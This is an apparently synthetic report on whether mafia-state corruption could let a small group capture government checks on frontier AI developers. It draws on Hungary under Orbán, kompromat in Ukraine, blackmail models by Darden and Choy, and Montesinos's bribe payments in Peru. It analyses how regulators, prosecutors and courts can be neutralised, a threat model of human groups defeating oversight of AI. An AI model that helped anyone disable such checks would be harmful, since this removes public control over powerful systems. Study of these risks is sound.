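# Could mafia-state corruption let a small group capture government checks on frontier AI?

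## What a mafia state is, and what capturing a check on AI would mean

In a mafia state, the rulers run the central institutions like a criminal organisation, for their own power and wealth. The fullest theory comes from the Hungarian sociologist Bálint Magyar, who developed it to describe his own country under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 until his election defeat in April 2026. Such a state still has police, prosecutors, judges and regulators, but they serve the ruling network when it has something at stake.

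Governments rely on the same kinds of official to restrain frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of developers build these systems. Suppose a regulator finds that one of them released a model without the legally required safety tests. The regulator sends the file to a prosecutor, who owes the job to a minister whose family has a stake in the company's data centres. The judge who would hear the case once took a bribe to settle another, and the minister's associates know about it. Nobody has to give an order for the case to stall. The prosecutor asks for more evidence, a deadline passes, and the developer carries on, even though the law hasn't changed and the regulator is still operating. The question is whether a small group could deliberately arrange this across enough offices that no public body could stop it from using frontier AI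 as it liked.

### Magyar's theory

Magyar (2016) argues in *Post-Communist Mafia State* that Orbán's pursuit of power and officials' theft of public money are a single process, which Orbán's other critics treated as two. In his account, power brings in wealth and wealth secures power. Public policy is a by-product of both, and its decisions have "no professional motives only consequences".

Magyar calls the group at the centre the *adopted political family*. It is an informal network, with no legal existence, of relatives, loyal officials and dependent businessmen around one chief patron. In *The Post-communist Mafia State as a Form of Criminal State*, he puts its core at perhaps one or two dozen people, some of whom hold the highest public posts while others hold none. This circle makes the decisions, and parliament, the cabinet, the tax office and the prosecutors formalise them. Outsiders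 can therefore infer little about an official's influence from their rank.

Magyar thinks that in Hungary the businessmen depend on the ruler, whereas many accounts of post-communist countries describe oligarchs capturing the state. An oligarch, in his usage, usually runs a lawful business but has illegitimate access to government favours. Hungary's political family appoints its own oligarchs and can ruin them through the legislature, the tax authorities, the prosecutors or the police. It can easily blackmail a firm that sells mainly at home, cannot move and depends on state contracts or concessions, but a firm that can move abroad and earns its money in a competitive market is much harder to reach.

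Magyar says a mafia state can form only if two conditions hold. One political actor must monopolise power and subdue the institutions meant to check it. The country must also have left communism with almost no private property, so that much of its new wealth came from a privatisation few people trusted. The United States, where several leading AI developers are based, does not meet the second condition. Someone could still use a mafia state's method of controlling officials there, but Magyar gives no reason to expect the whole social order to develop as well.

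Magyar is also a partisan source. He was a liberal member of parliament and twice served as education minister, in governments that Orbán's party, Fidesz, opposed.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2024

In 2010, Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 53 per cent of the valid votes, which let it rewrite the constitution on its own. The legal changes that followed are on the public record, though the motive is open to interpretation.

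Parliament lengthened the Chief Prosecutor's term to nine years, lifted the retirement rule for the incumbent, ended the right of members to question the office-holder formally in the chamber, and required a two-thirds vote for a successor. An opposition with an ordinary majority could not have chosen a new prosecutor by itself. The post outlasted the April 2026 election by three months, until, as Euronews' *Hungary prosecutor resigns under pressure in political win for Magyar* (2026) reported, its holder gave way. (The Magyar of that headline is Péter Magyar, the politician who beat Orbán.)

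The prosecutors' use of their independence from parliament is harder to establish. In its *2024 Rule of Law Report*, the European Commission reported about 360 corruption convictions in Hungary for the previous year. Most cases involved low to mid-tier officials, and convictions of senior ones were rare, according to The Irish Times' *Failure by Hungary to tackle high-level corruption a 'serious concern'* (2024). The Irish news site The Journal quoted the Commission's concern about the lack of a record of investigations into top officials "and their immediate circle". These figures would fit either a captured prosecution service or a government of honest ministers with some corrupt lower-level officials. The Commission also reported concerns about nepotism and clientelism in the upper administration, which makes the second explanation less plausible.

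The government gained control of the courts partly through personnel rules. Parliament cut the compulsory retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed many senior judges, and set up a National Office for the Judiciary whose president could move cases between courts. Its first president was the wife of a Fidesz member of the European Parliament. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court and a frequent critic of the government, lost his post. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled in his favor, and he received damages but was not reinstated.

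Magyar counts the State Audit Office among the bodies that the government had taken over by the spring of 2011. *The Defeat of Viktor Orbán's Mafia State*, by Magyar and the political scientist Bálint Madlovics, lists the office's selective investigations and fines among the tools that later held challengers down, until 2022. The Fiscal Council, an expert body that reviews the budget, lost its entire professional staff, and a ministerial order kept other institutions under the ministry from hiring them. This may be the most instructive case for AI, because a government institute that tests models can't do its job without people who know how to test them, and a minister can disperse those people without repealing any law.

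In broadcasting, parliament gave the head of the media authority power to issue decrees. European Newsroom's *The EU better prepared to uphold the rule of law* reports that the Commission's 2024 complaints covered the make-up of the media regulator and the secrecy around state advertising and media ownership. The capture was incomplete, as independent news sites and video channels kept working online. Madlovics and Magyar give them much of the credit for the opposition's rise.

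Magyar's best example of offices working together is the case of ESMA, an outdoor advertising company. By his account, the owner refused an offer for the firm, made on behalf of a favoured oligarch with a minister's help. Tax inspectors then arrived. The owner still refused to sell, so parliament passed an amendment that took away the firm's concession-based business, and then a second one that spared its rival. After several years of poor business, the owner sold at a depressed price to a more recently favoured oligarch. Parliament then repealed the rule that had made the business impossible to run.

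The inspectors need not have known any of this. Magyar stresses that the people who understood the whole operation were separate from those who carried out its steps, and a tax audit is lawful by itself. A network therefore has to bind only the people who plan the sequence of steps, a much smaller group than everyone who takes part.

Magyar and Madlovics (2019) went further and alleged that Orbán's quarrel with the European Union came from a need to shield himself and his circle from law enforcement. Orbán explained his policies differently, partly as an effort to build a national bourgeoisie, and his government dismissed the work of the anti-corruption group Transparency International as interference with national sovereignty. In *From Petty Corruption to Criminal State*, Madlovics and Magyar (2019) report Orbán's explanation but reject it because a model of private interest accounts for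 more of what is known. That is a reasonable way to choose between models, but it doesn't prove any one person's motives.

### How it differs from other corruption

The same paper sorts corruption by who starts it and who dominates whom. In petty bribery, an individual or a firm makes case-by-case deals with an official, and either side can refuse. In state capture, private interests outside government bend laws and offices to their benefit, and politicians become dependent on them. In a kleptocracy, as Madlovics and Magyar use the word, a head of state runs a shadow business and plays oligarchs off against one another without controlling them. A mafia state is the only type in which the rulers subdue both the oligarchs and the rest of the state. The last column of the table is an inference from these descriptions.

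| Pattern | Who initiates | Who profits | Who is protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petty bribery | A citizen or firm wanting a favour, or an official wanting a payment | The two parties to the deal | Nobody, beyond the single case |
| State capture | Oligarchs or organised criminals outside government | The outside interest and the politicians it pays | The outside interest, in the offices it has captured |
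| Kleptocracy | The head of state and an inner circle | The inner circle, which takes a cut from competing oligarchs | The inner circle, as far as its partial control reaches |
| Mafia state | The chief patron | The adopted political family | Loyal members at every level, through prosecutors, courts and tax office |

Júlia Vásárhelyi makes the same distinction in the preface to Magyar and Vásárhelyi's *Twenty-Five Sides of a Post-Communist Mafia State* (2017). The Sicilian mafia surrounds the state from outside, whereas in Hungary, she writes, "the state is itself the mafia".

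The difference affects what an investigator would find. Corruption researchers survey firms about whether they must pay bribes to win public contracts. Madlovics and Magyar point out that in the top-down pattern a firm may never get the chance to bribe anyone, because the patron has already picked the winner. For the same reason, an auditor who searched an AI regulator for bribes could find none even if the regulator had been captured.

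They also describe an intermediate case, in which the head of a single ministry fills it with clients and runs it as a racket. Such rackets are fragile because an election can remove the boss and prosecutors outside the ministry remain free to act. But if one or two offices held most of the power over frontier AI, a small group might need only a racket of that size.

### Whether the label exaggerates

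Moisés Naím of the Carnegie Endowment gave "mafia state" a wider meaning. In *Mafia States*, Naím (2012) applied it to governments whose senior officials join or lead criminal enterprises, such as drug trafficking, smuggling and money laundering, and treat protecting those businesses as state policy. He named Bulgaria, Guinea-Bissau, Montenegro, Myanmar, Ukraine and Venezuela.

The political scientist Peter Andreas disputed both Naím's alarm about mafia states and the term itself in their 2012 exchange, *Measuring the Mafia-State Menace*. Andreas argued that collusion between governments and criminals is old. Bootleggers bought whole police departments in the United States during Prohibition, and Fulgencio Batista's Cuba welcomed American gangsters in the 1940s and 1950s. He called the term "flawed, misleading, and applied so erratically as to become nearly meaningless". Naím had cited the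 Mexican anti-drug chiefs who went to prison for trafficking, and Andreas replied that in a real mafia state those generals would be running the trade. Naím offered little defence of the term, but answered that globalisation had made illicit markets far larger and more varied, and that some governments now led criminal enterprises where earlier ones had only helped them.

The historical objection is not a problem here, because an older pattern provides more evidence about how it works. The complaint about blurred cases is more serious, as Bulgaria shows. Naím lists it largely because of an American diplomatic cable about crime bosses who gave money to all the major parties to keep their influence whoever governed. Magyar would call that state capture, and he counts Hungary as the only mafia state among the European Union's post-communist members. His rulers also tame or eliminate the underworld,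 while Naím's go into business with it. From here on, this report uses "mafia state" in Magyar's narrower sense. Andreas's remark about the generals suggests a useful test for it, which is whether the insiders go to prison.

Magyar faced a similar charge in 2001, when critics of his first article on the subject took his categories for metaphors, according to the publisher's description of his book. He replies that the term is "neither impulsive, nor sensationalist" and refers to how the ruling elite organises itself, through kinship, shared business and obedience to one head. He also concludes that the network meets the Hungarian Criminal Code's definition of a criminal organisation, which is three or more people who act in concert over an extended period in order to commit crimes. This is a sociologist's interpretation of the code and has no legal authority.

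In *Democracy for Losers* (2020), the legal scholar Stephen Holmes accepts much of the mafia-state analysis but thinks the metaphor leaves out something important. Orbán held power because many Hungarians supported him, and corruption cannot explain their support. Holmes wants more attention paid to what Orbán told them. His point may also apply to officials. A prosecutor who shields the ruler because she believes in his cause has no crime to confess and would not be tempted by an offer of immunity.

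### Capturing a check

In this report, a *check* is a public body's power to inspect, delay, block or punish a frontier AI developer or a government user of its systems. A small group has captured a check when the officials who hold it use it, or choose not to use it, to serve that group instead of the check's legal purpose. The group might be in government, in a company, or in both.

Capture is easiest to see when it changes the rules. When Hungary's Constitutional Court found a law unconstitutional, the governing majority wrote the law into the constitution. A legislature could do something comparable for an AI developer by raising the threshold for mandatory testing until that developer's next model fell just below it. Non-enforcement is harder to trace. Officials can hold an incident report for a second opinion or leave a technical inspector's post vacant, and a prosecutor can decline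 a case for lack of evidence. Delay can have the same effect as refusal because AI develops so quickly that the model under investigation may be out of use before the inquiry ends. Officials can also use a check against the group's rivals, as the tax inspectors did with ESMA, and a regulator can look vigorous by punishing one developer while it protects another.

Enforcement can be weak without capture, either because the government openly prefers light regulation and defends it to voters or because the regulator is short of money. A stalled case looks much the same from outside whatever the cause. The best evidence of capture is that the regulator acts quickly against companies without political connections and slowly against those with them, and that the officials involved benefit from the difference.

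For the mafia-state pattern to disable government restraint on frontier AI, three conditions would have to hold.

1. Officials can be bound. A share of illegal income, together with the fear of punishment for having taken it, must keep prosecutors, judges and regulators obedient even when the law and their own judgement point the other way.
2. The relevant checks are few enough to bind. If courts, legislatures, foreign regulators and rival agencies can each stop a developer independently, the network has to hold all of them, and one honest office could undo the work.
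3. AI does not make the bond unnecessary or unworkable. A leader whose AI systems can do the work of officials and police may have no need to corrupt anyone, and the same technology in other hands might expose the hidden payments on which the bond depends.

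## How shared illegal gains tie officials to a ruler

A ruler who knows that a prosecutor takes bribes, and has let her go on taking them, can get her to drop a case by reminding her that he knows. Dismissing her would be public and would leave her free to talk. The political scientist Keith Darden described this way of governing in *Blackmail as a Tool of State Domination* (2001), an article about Ukraine under President Leonid Kuchma (1994–2005), and called it a "blackmail state". The Russian word for the evidence is *kompromat*, short for "compromising material", and it has also come to mean the system of rule that depends on such evidence.

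### Ukraine under Kuchma

The economist James Choy, in *Kompromat* (2020), quotes Darden's description of the system's three elements. Kuchma's government accepted and even encouraged corruption among the elite, so people in high positions came to expect impunity. The tax ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police, all under the president's control, watched them and kept files of evidence. When the president needed something from one of them, his agencies brought out the file. As long as the person complied, the state only watched and threatened, and sometimes took a share of the money.

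The Ukrainian political analyst Mykola Riabchuk, in *Специфічна сила «слабкої держави»* ("The peculiar strength of a 'weak state'"), traces the fact that almost everyone with property in Ukraine had something to hide to the privatisation of the mid-1990s, when well-placed people acquired state property for next to nothing through shady deals. Dozens of laws were contradictory or incomplete, so it was easy to get rich but hard to do so legally. Prosecutors then decided whether to open a case against someone largely according to that person's loyalty.

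The evidence for how Kuchma used the files comes from secret recordings made in his office. Mykola Melnychenko, one of his guards, bugged it over three years with old KGB equipment, according to Taras Kuzio's *Parliamentary Elections in the "Blackmail State"*. The Socialist leader Oleksandr Moroz revealed the recordings in November 2000, as Human Rights Watch reported. Kuchma has denied wrongdoing and said that someone doctored them, and in 2011 a Kyiv court threw out a criminal case against him in which prosecutors had relied on them. Riabchuk accepts Darden's analysis but still calls the conversations alleged.

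In 1999 recordings that Choy quotes, Kuchma wants the votes that the heads of collective farms can deliver in the coming election. He tells Leonid Derkach, the head of the security service, to send a tax official to each of them with a reminder of "how much material we have on you". He tells the interior minister, Yuriy Kravchenko, that there is a case on virtually every farm head, and that those who do not produce the votes will be "where you should be" the next day. No money changes hands, and the messenger is a tax official, who has every right to visit a farm. Because the agencies had files on nearly everyone, Kuchma did not have to predict who would be disloyal.

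Riabchuk thinks the great advantage of this method is that the government can pursue its opponents on charges that look non-political and follow the letter of the law. An outside investigator would find a guilty defendant and a valid warrant. The abuse is that the prosecutor does not charge other people who are equally guilty, and nobody outside the office can easily count those cases.

That makes the chief prosecutor unusually valuable to the ruler. Kuzio reports that during the scandal over the recordings Kuchma reluctantly let go the heads of the interior ministry, the security service and customs, but defended the General Prosecutor, Mykhaylo Potebenko, to the end. Kuzio judges that Potebenko had shielded Kuchma with an inept and incomplete investigation into the murder of the journalist Georgy Gongadze. A president can replace a security chief and still have files collected, but a new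 prosecutor might charge the president or people to whom he has promised impunity.

A ruler can also put pressure on an official by holding compromising material about a relative. In 2011, under President Viktor Yanukovych, the chairman of Ukraine's Supreme Court decided not to stand for another term, and a Yanukovych loyalist came to lead the court. *The "Blackmail State" Re-Emerges in Ukraine*, published in Eurasia Daily Monitor, cites Ukrainian experts who claimed that the chairman stepped aside in a deal under which prosecutors dropped criminal charges against his daughter. Their claim is not a finding by a court or an inquiry. If it is true, he could be pressured through his daughter even though his own record was clean.

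Rulers outside the former Soviet Union have also used this method. Choy cites Darden's example of Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, prime minister of Pakistan in the 1970s, who set up a "dossier cell" to write reports on crimes by the country's elite. A later government inquiry found that many of the reports described serious offences and that nobody appeared to have acted on them. Bhutto paid for the investigations but kept the results secret, which makes little sense if he wanted to reduce crime.

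Kuchma's case also shows that kompromat can be collected on the ruler, since the people who handle his secrets are well placed to record him. According to Kuzio, both the president's agencies and rival elite groups collected kompromat, and a guard compiled the most damaging file, on Kuchma himself.

### Why graft can strengthen a hierarchy

Darden (2008) argued in *The Integrity of Corrupt States* that, under some conditions, bribery and embezzlement hold the state's chain of command together. He drew on a comparison of 132 countries and a detailed study of Ukraine. Economists, by contrast, have mostly treated corruption as a failure of control, in which officials take bribes that their superiors would stop if they could.

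The comparison concerned state capacity, or how well a government can do what it sets out to do. According to Riabchuk's summary, the data covered the ability to collect taxes, keep public order, provide basic services and control crime. Ukraine did worse than Western democracies but much better than the weak or failing states with which analysts often grouped it. Darden concluded that where leaders systematically track graft and grant it as an informal payment for compliance, officials have an added incentive to obey and a strong reason to fear prosecution if they don't. Such a state can be good at collecting taxes, keeping order and repressing its opponents.

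An *illicit rent* is income that an official or ally gets illegally from an office or a political favour. It ties the recipient to the ruler because the ruler can both withdraw the income and punish the recipient for having taken it. An official who loses the ruler's permission to steal may go to prison for what he has already stolen, whereas one who loses only a salary can look for another job.

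Shared illegal gains tie officials to a ruler only if he knows who is taking what. When officials steal on their own account, he cannot cut off the income or prove the crime, and the officials in each office serve themselves. *Institutionalized Corruption and the Kleptocratic State* makes a similar distinction between weak dictators, under whom corrupt officials compete, and strong dictators, who run corruption as a monopoly and use it to buy loyalty and reduce the risk of a palace revolution.

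Riabchuk argues that Ukraine's rulers needed blackmail because the ban on the Communist Party left nobody able to direct the Soviet ministries, councils and courts that the Party had coordinated. Blackmail took over that role. Regional bosses began to obey, and taxes began to reach the treasury. He also argues that the system needs one centre of power. It could not work properly after the constitutional changes of 2004 moved powers from the president to parliament and the cabinet, and in his account Yanukovych later restored both the concentration of power and the blackmail. This suggests that countries are better protected when their courts, prosecutors and regulators answer to different people.

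Evidence from the 132 countries can refute the claim that widespread graft always means a collapsing state, because one well-run corrupt state is enough to disprove it. But this evidence can't show that graft made any state more capable. Causation may run the other way, since a state with a large and competent police force is better able to keep files on its officials. Something else may also produce both, as the Soviet Union did when it left its successors with big security services and an economy that officials could plunder.

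Officials can also be loyal because they believe in the ruler, which gives him less need to let them steal. In *Corruption in Autocracies*, Hollyer and Wantchekon (2011) point out that corruption varies widely even among autocracies with capable governments, and they attribute part of the difference to the regime's ideological appeal. Stephen Holmes makes a similar criticism of the mafia-state analysis of Hungary.

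Measurements of corruption are also unreliable. PONARS Eurasia's *Developing New Measurements of State Institutional Capacity* compares two indices for 2000 to 2005. The World Bank's index shows corruption falling in Russia and rising in China, with the two countries level at the end. Transparency International's shows it rising in Russia and barely changing in China, which ended up half as corrupt as Russia. These indices also estimate how much corruption there is, whereas Darden's argument depends on whether the ruler keeps track of it. The evidence on that point comes from Ukraine, where Melnychenko's recordings happened to give researchers a view of the president's office that they lack almost everywhere else.

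A state can also be strong in some respects and ineffective in others. Riabchuk calls the blackmail state dysfunctional because it served the elite fairly well but failed to meet citizens' basic needs. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) similarly found that ruling networks in Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Moldova used some powers of government to make money or enforce discipline and disabled others. So a government whose tax office frightens every company might still deliberately keep its AI safety regulator from doing anything.

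### A model of rule by blackmail

Choy asks why a ruler who is willing to extort money would bother to collect evidence, when he could threaten anyone, guilty or innocent. He answers that force works much better when the public supports it, and the public likes to see criminals punished. He gives the example of the Easter Rising of 1916, when armed Irish nationalists seized the centre of Dublin. Most Irish people opposed the rebels at first, but opinion turned against the British government after it executed the rebel leaders, which many thought too harsh. A ruler who can prove a crime can threaten a heavier punishment, because the public will be angry at the offender.

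In the simplest version of Choy's model, all citizens are alike, and each has a lawful income *y*. If they all commit crimes, each loses *m* in lawful income from the damage and gains *k* from crime. Choy assumes that *k* is smaller than *m*, so crime makes the country poorer. The ruler can tax lawful income at a rate of at most *τ*, which Choy calls fiscal capacity. The police detect each crime with probability *p*, and a higher *p* costs more. When they catch someone, the ruler can publish the evidence, which leads to an extra punishment *π*, or keep it secret in return for a payment *b*.

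Three constraints limit what the ruler can demand. The payment can't be larger than the punishment it averts (*b* ≤ *π*), because a criminal facing a loss of 40 would rather suffer it than pay 50. The expected payment, which is *b* times the chance *p* of having to pay it, can't be larger than the certain gain from the crime (*pb* ≤ *k*). Otherwise a citizen thinking about the crime stays honest, and the ruler has nothing to blackmail him with. A criminal also can't pay more than he has left after tax.

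Suppose that *y* = 100, *m* = 20, *k* = 10, *τ* = 0.3 and *π* = 40, and that the police can detect a quarter of all crimes (*p* = 0.25) at a cost of 2 per citizen. These numbers are illustrative and not Choy's. The ruler has three options.

The ruler can deter crime by publishing the evidence against everyone he catches. The expected punishment is 0.25 × 40 = 10, which cancels the gain, so nobody commits crimes. He collects 30 in tax, pays 2 for the police and keeps 28. If he ignores crime instead, he spends nothing on police, but lawful income falls to 80 and his tax to 24. He can also tolerate crime and blackmail the criminals he catches. He then collects 24 in tax and pays 2 for the police, but a quarter of the citizens pay him 40 each, which adds 10 per citizen, and he keeps 32.

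| Ruler's choice | Ruler's net revenue | Left for each citizen, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deter crime | 28 | 70 | 98 |
| Ignore crime | 24 | 66 | 90 |
| Tolerate crime and blackmail | 32 | 56 | 88 |

The deterring ruler and the blackmailing ruler have the same police force, catch offenders at the same rate and spend the same amount. They differ only in what they do with the files. A ruler who switches from deterrence to blackmail gains 4, while his citizens lose 14.

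The figures fit Choy's propositions if two further conditions hold. First, a criminal must be able to afford the payment of 40, which he can because he has 66 after tax. Second, the last percentage point of detection must cost the ruler no more than the 0.4 it brings in as payments. If the cost of policing rises with the square of *p*, that percentage point costs about 0.16, so the second condition also holds.

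When both policies use the same amount of policing, deterrence yields *τy* minus the cost of the police, and blackmail yields *τ*(*y* − *m*) + *k* minus the same cost. Blackmail is therefore better for the ruler when *k* > *τm*, which means the criminals' gain, which he can take from them, exceeds the tax he loses because crime has damaged the economy. Here the gain is 10 and the lost tax is 6. If the ruler could tax at more than 50 per cent, he would do better to deter crime, because the lost tax would exceed the criminals' gain.

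Most of the countries that matter for frontier AI are rich and have efficient tax offices, but a good tax system protects less well against a ruler who wants favours than against one who wants money. Choy notes that the payment can take the form of political support or another favour, and a favour may be worth more to the ruler than the person doing it loses. Suppose that letting an investigation lapse is worth one and a half times as much to the ruler as the prosecutor loses by it. The inequality then becomes 1.5*k* > *τm*. At a tax rate of 60 per cent, blackmail for cash would lose, 10 to 12, but blackmail for obedience would win, 15 to 12.

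Choy also considers a society in which the rich can pay more than the poor. If crimes by both groups do equal harm, the ruler may tolerate crimes by the rich while deterring crimes by the poor. This would explain why kompromat mostly involves elites, and why a government can be strict with street crime but lenient with its own ministers.

In the model, public anger makes up part of *π*, together with the state's ability to broadcast evidence of a crime. Under a government that cares about the general welfare, more anger at criminals makes crime easier to deter. Under one that only wants revenue, it also raises the amount the ruler can charge for silence, and can lead the ruler to switch from deterrence to blackmail. Public hatred of corruption may therefore make blackmail more useful to a bad ruler. This effect can fade if too much evidence is released. *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But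 Ruin Reputations* (Hübert and Little, 2021) notes the sociologist Alena Ledeneva's finding, in *How Russia Really Works* (2006), that candidates in the Russian election campaigns of the 1990s released so much kompromat that voters came to ignore all but the most scandalous. When the public stops reacting, *π* is small, and an official has little reason to pay for silence.

In Choy's model, the ruler alone decides whether the public learns of a crime. A free press or an independent prosecutor would end that control. The ruler could no longer demand something in return for keeping a crime secret, because someone else might reveal it.

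### Very weak and very strong police

*Police capacity* is Choy's term for how cheaply the state can detect crimes. In the model, blackmail appears when police capacity is very low, can give way to deterrence in the middle range, and returns when police capacity is very high.

When policing is least effective, the ruler can't afford enough police to deter everyone from crime, but a small force still catches a few people who will pay. With better police, deterrence becomes affordable, and the larger tax base makes it worthwhile. When policing is most effective, blackmail returns because there is a limit to what criminals can pay. Suppose the punishment *π* is equivalent to losing 100, but a criminal has only 54. A ruler who deters crime can threaten the full 100, so he needs to catch only one criminal in ten to cancel a gain of 10 from crime. A ruler who blackmails can demand at most 54, so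 he must catch almost one in five to collect an average of 10 per criminal. Because blackmail takes more policing, the ruler who uses it benefits more when policing becomes cheap.

A second example shows all three ranges. It keeps *y*, *m* and *k* as before, sets *τ* at 0.45 and *π* at 100, and lets the cost of policing rise with the square of *p*. The ruler chooses how much policing to buy.

| Cost of catching one criminal in ten | Net revenue from deterrence | Net revenue from blackmail |
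|---|---|---|
| 10 (low police capacity) | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 1 (moderate) | 44.0 | 42.6 |
| 0.1 (very high) | 44.9 | 45.7 |

The margins are small, and with other values for tax and punishment the middle range disappears and blackmail does better throughout. But the effect at the top keeps the same direction. If a ruler already has good police and criminals can't pay the full price of their silence, making detection cheaper favours blackmail. AI surveillance would be one way to make it cheaper.

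Choy puts many African states in the low range, Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew and Germany under Bismarck in the middle, and Russia at the top. He argues that the Soviet Union left Russia and its neighbours with an enormous security apparatus and almost no tax system. Russia did not issue taxpayer numbers until 1998, while the United States began issuing social security numbers in 1935. These illustrations fit the model, but Choy does not test it on data.

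He also explains how a country might get stuck with rule by blackmail. A ruler who relies on blackmail gains more from better surveillance than from a better tax office, so he invests in surveillance, which makes blackmail even more attractive the next year. As a result, two countries that start out much alike can grow increasingly different.

### Whether officials can trust the ruler

Choy assumes that the ruler announces his demands in advance and keeps to them, which is a strong assumption about a blackmailer. In the first example, the ruler already demands the full 40, but he still has the file after the criminal pays and could demand another 40. If everyone expected him to do this, the expected payment would be 0.25 × 80 = 20, twice the gain from the crime, and nobody would commit it.

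Choy suggests that the ruler limits his demands to protect his reputation, because if he asked for too much, word would spread among potential criminals and he would lose his income. This is plausible for a ruler who deals with thousands of smugglers and expects to govern for decades, but less so for one who faces an election he may lose or who needs one large favour from one regulator.

The threat must also be believable. In his 1959 lecture *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) observed that carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so he must persuade the victim that he would go through with it. A ruler who publishes the file on his chief prosecutor loses a useful prosecutor and gives her every reason to tell what she knows about him. The more she knows, the less she has to fear exposure, though if she knows too much, he might prefer a harsher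 way to silence her.

The political scientists Hübert and Little ask why anyone would agree to work under such a threat. In their model, a leader relies on his secret police chief to report which groups are dangerous. The chief wants harsher treatment of these groups than the leader does, so he is tempted to exaggerate the danger. If the leader holds kompromat on the chief and can release it when the chief seems to have lied, the chief's reports become believable, and both men can be better off. But the chief can refuse the job, so the leader has to make it attractive enough to outweigh the risk that the material leaks by accident, or that the leader wrongly suspects him and releases it.

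They also find that an organisation known for employing compromised people damages the reputation of everyone who joins it. If outsiders already assume the worst about its staff, releasing a file does little to change their opinion, so the threat of release is weaker. For kompromat to work, the organisation therefore has to attract enough people who have nothing to hide. An AI regulator would struggle to do this, because engineers who can test a frontier model have good job offers elsewhere, and those with clean records would have the most to lose by joining an office with a bad name.

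### Reward and exposure

In the first worked example, criminals steal 10 and pay the ruler 10 on average, so crime leaves them no better off than honesty. When policing is expensive, Choy's criminals keep some of their gains, but only because the ruler can't afford to catch more of them. Darden's ruler, by contrast, lets officials keep part of what they take as payment for obedience.

Officials in a mafia state can therefore have two reasons to obey. One is the illicit rent they expect to keep receiving. The other is *exposure*, the punishment they would face if someone used the evidence of their past crimes. A single act can create both. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's secret police in the 1990s, filmed politicians and others accepting bribes, so each bribe also produced evidence against the person who took it. A *bound official* is one who obeys the ruling network for both reasons.

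The reward and the risk of exposure fail under different conditions. The reward works only while the ruler can pay and officials expect him to stay in power, and a richer rival can outbid him. The risk of exposure continues after the payments stop. Suppose a judge receives 10 a year from the ruler and would lose 40 if the evidence against her came out. A rival who offers her 15 a year is offering more than the ruler, but she will still refuse unless he can also protect her from that evidence. An amnesty would remove her fear of prosecution but not her reason to want the 10 a year.

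Whether the threat of exposure keeps the judge loyal also depends on who has the evidence. If a rival faction gets a copy of the file, it can give the judge orders as easily as the ruler can. If an honest prosecutor gets it, the judge may have more to gain from confessing than from holding out, and may then desert the ruler.

Many people who matter to the ruler will be bound by only one of the two ties, reward or exposure. A minister's friend who receives a lawful contract, or an inspector who hopes for a well-paid job with the company she inspects, has a reward but has committed no crime that anyone could reveal. A businessman with an old tax offence may be vulnerable to exposure and receive no reward. openDemocracy described later pressure on such businessmen in Ukraine, where the authorities reportedly demanded money and political support, or testimony against the government's opponents.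 Such testimony would also help prosecutors build a case against another person.

### Collective liability and suspended punishment in Russia

Darden and Choy describe a ruler who deals with each person separately, while Ledeneva's work on Russia shows how officials can bind one another through *krugovaya poruka*, or collective liability. Under the tsars, the households of a village were jointly responsible for its taxes and army recruits, so each had a reason to make sure its neighbours contributed. Ledeneva applies this old term to modern circles of officials and businessmen, who cover for one another because if one falls, the others could too. If a member of such a circle wants to confess, his colleagues have their own reasons to stop him, so the ruler may never need to know about it.

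Shared illegal gains can also work against the ruler. When the evidence against each official implicates several others, he can't punish one without alarming the rest. Officials who hide their crimes from the public can also hide some of them from him.

Ledeneva's other idea is suspended punishment. Some systems have so many rules, or such contradictory ones, that nobody can run a business or an office without breaking some of them. The authorities ignore most offences and enforce the written law when somebody causes trouble. The ruler doesn't have to tempt anyone into crime, because ordinary work already exposes people to punishment. A government could do this to AI developers by writing safety rules that no company can fully meet and then enforcing them only against companies that have fallen out of favour.

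Choy quotes two of Ledeneva's interviews from Russia. A general who had led a regional anti-crime unit in the 1990s told her that his officers had the names, addresses and technical information they needed for a massive attack on the local gangs. But the gangs had protection from above, so the officers could only collect kompromat and wait for a good moment. Tatiana, an accountant at a regional bank in Novosibirsk, had started working with criminal groups because she had no other way to recover unpaid loans. The FSB, Russia's security service, raided her office and arrested her. When Ledeneva asked whether the agents were trying to reach the gang through her, Tatiana said they already knew the gangsters by name and had no interest in them. She thought they wanted the directors of other banks, and kompromat on the people who ran the city and the region.

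## What it cost to buy judges, legislators and broadcasters in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos filmed the people he bribed and made many of them sign receipts. Between 1998 and 2000 he paid judges, legislators and the owners of television channels, mainly to help get President Alberto Fujimori re-elected for a third term. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido used the receipts, the recordings and testimony to Congress to work out how much he paid each of them. Bribery rarely leaves such records, so Peru offers an unusual chance to compare what it costs to buy different checks on a government.

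Montesinos was an army officer until the army discharged him on charges of selling secret documents to the United States. He then worked as a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. He was officially only an adviser at the national intelligence service, but the Corte Superior de Justicia de Lima (2006) found that he was its head in practice and controlled its money. According to McMillan and Zoido, the service's secret budget grew more than fiftyfold in ten years, and by 2000 it left him about $1.1 million a month to spend without explanation. The interior ministry and the military sent about $750,000 more in unrecorded cash. His bookkeeper put the total from all sources at $8 million to $9 million a month.

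### The price list

The figures in the table are McMillan and Zoido's, in US dollars.

| Recipient | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000, or two to three times the official salary | $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000, against official pay of about $4,500 plus the same again for expenses | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
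| El Tío, a tabloid newspaper | About $60,000 | No estimate for all newspapers |
| Television channels | $500,000 for Channel 2 and $1.5 million for Channel 4 | More than $3 million |

Montesinos paid a typical television owner about a hundred times as much as a typical legislator, and a legislator somewhat more than a judge. Channel 4, which had the largest audience, cost him five times as much as all the opposition legislators together. Television as a whole cost about ten times as much as Congress. That gap is smaller because he had to pay many legislators but only a few broadcasters.

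Cash was only part of the payment. Montesinos also gave judges and politicians cars, houses and help with court cases, and one judge on the National Elections Board negotiated jobs for his wife and son. The government increased its advertising by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999 and let media companies settle unpaid taxes by running free advertisements. The prices in the table are therefore too low, by an unknown amount for each group.

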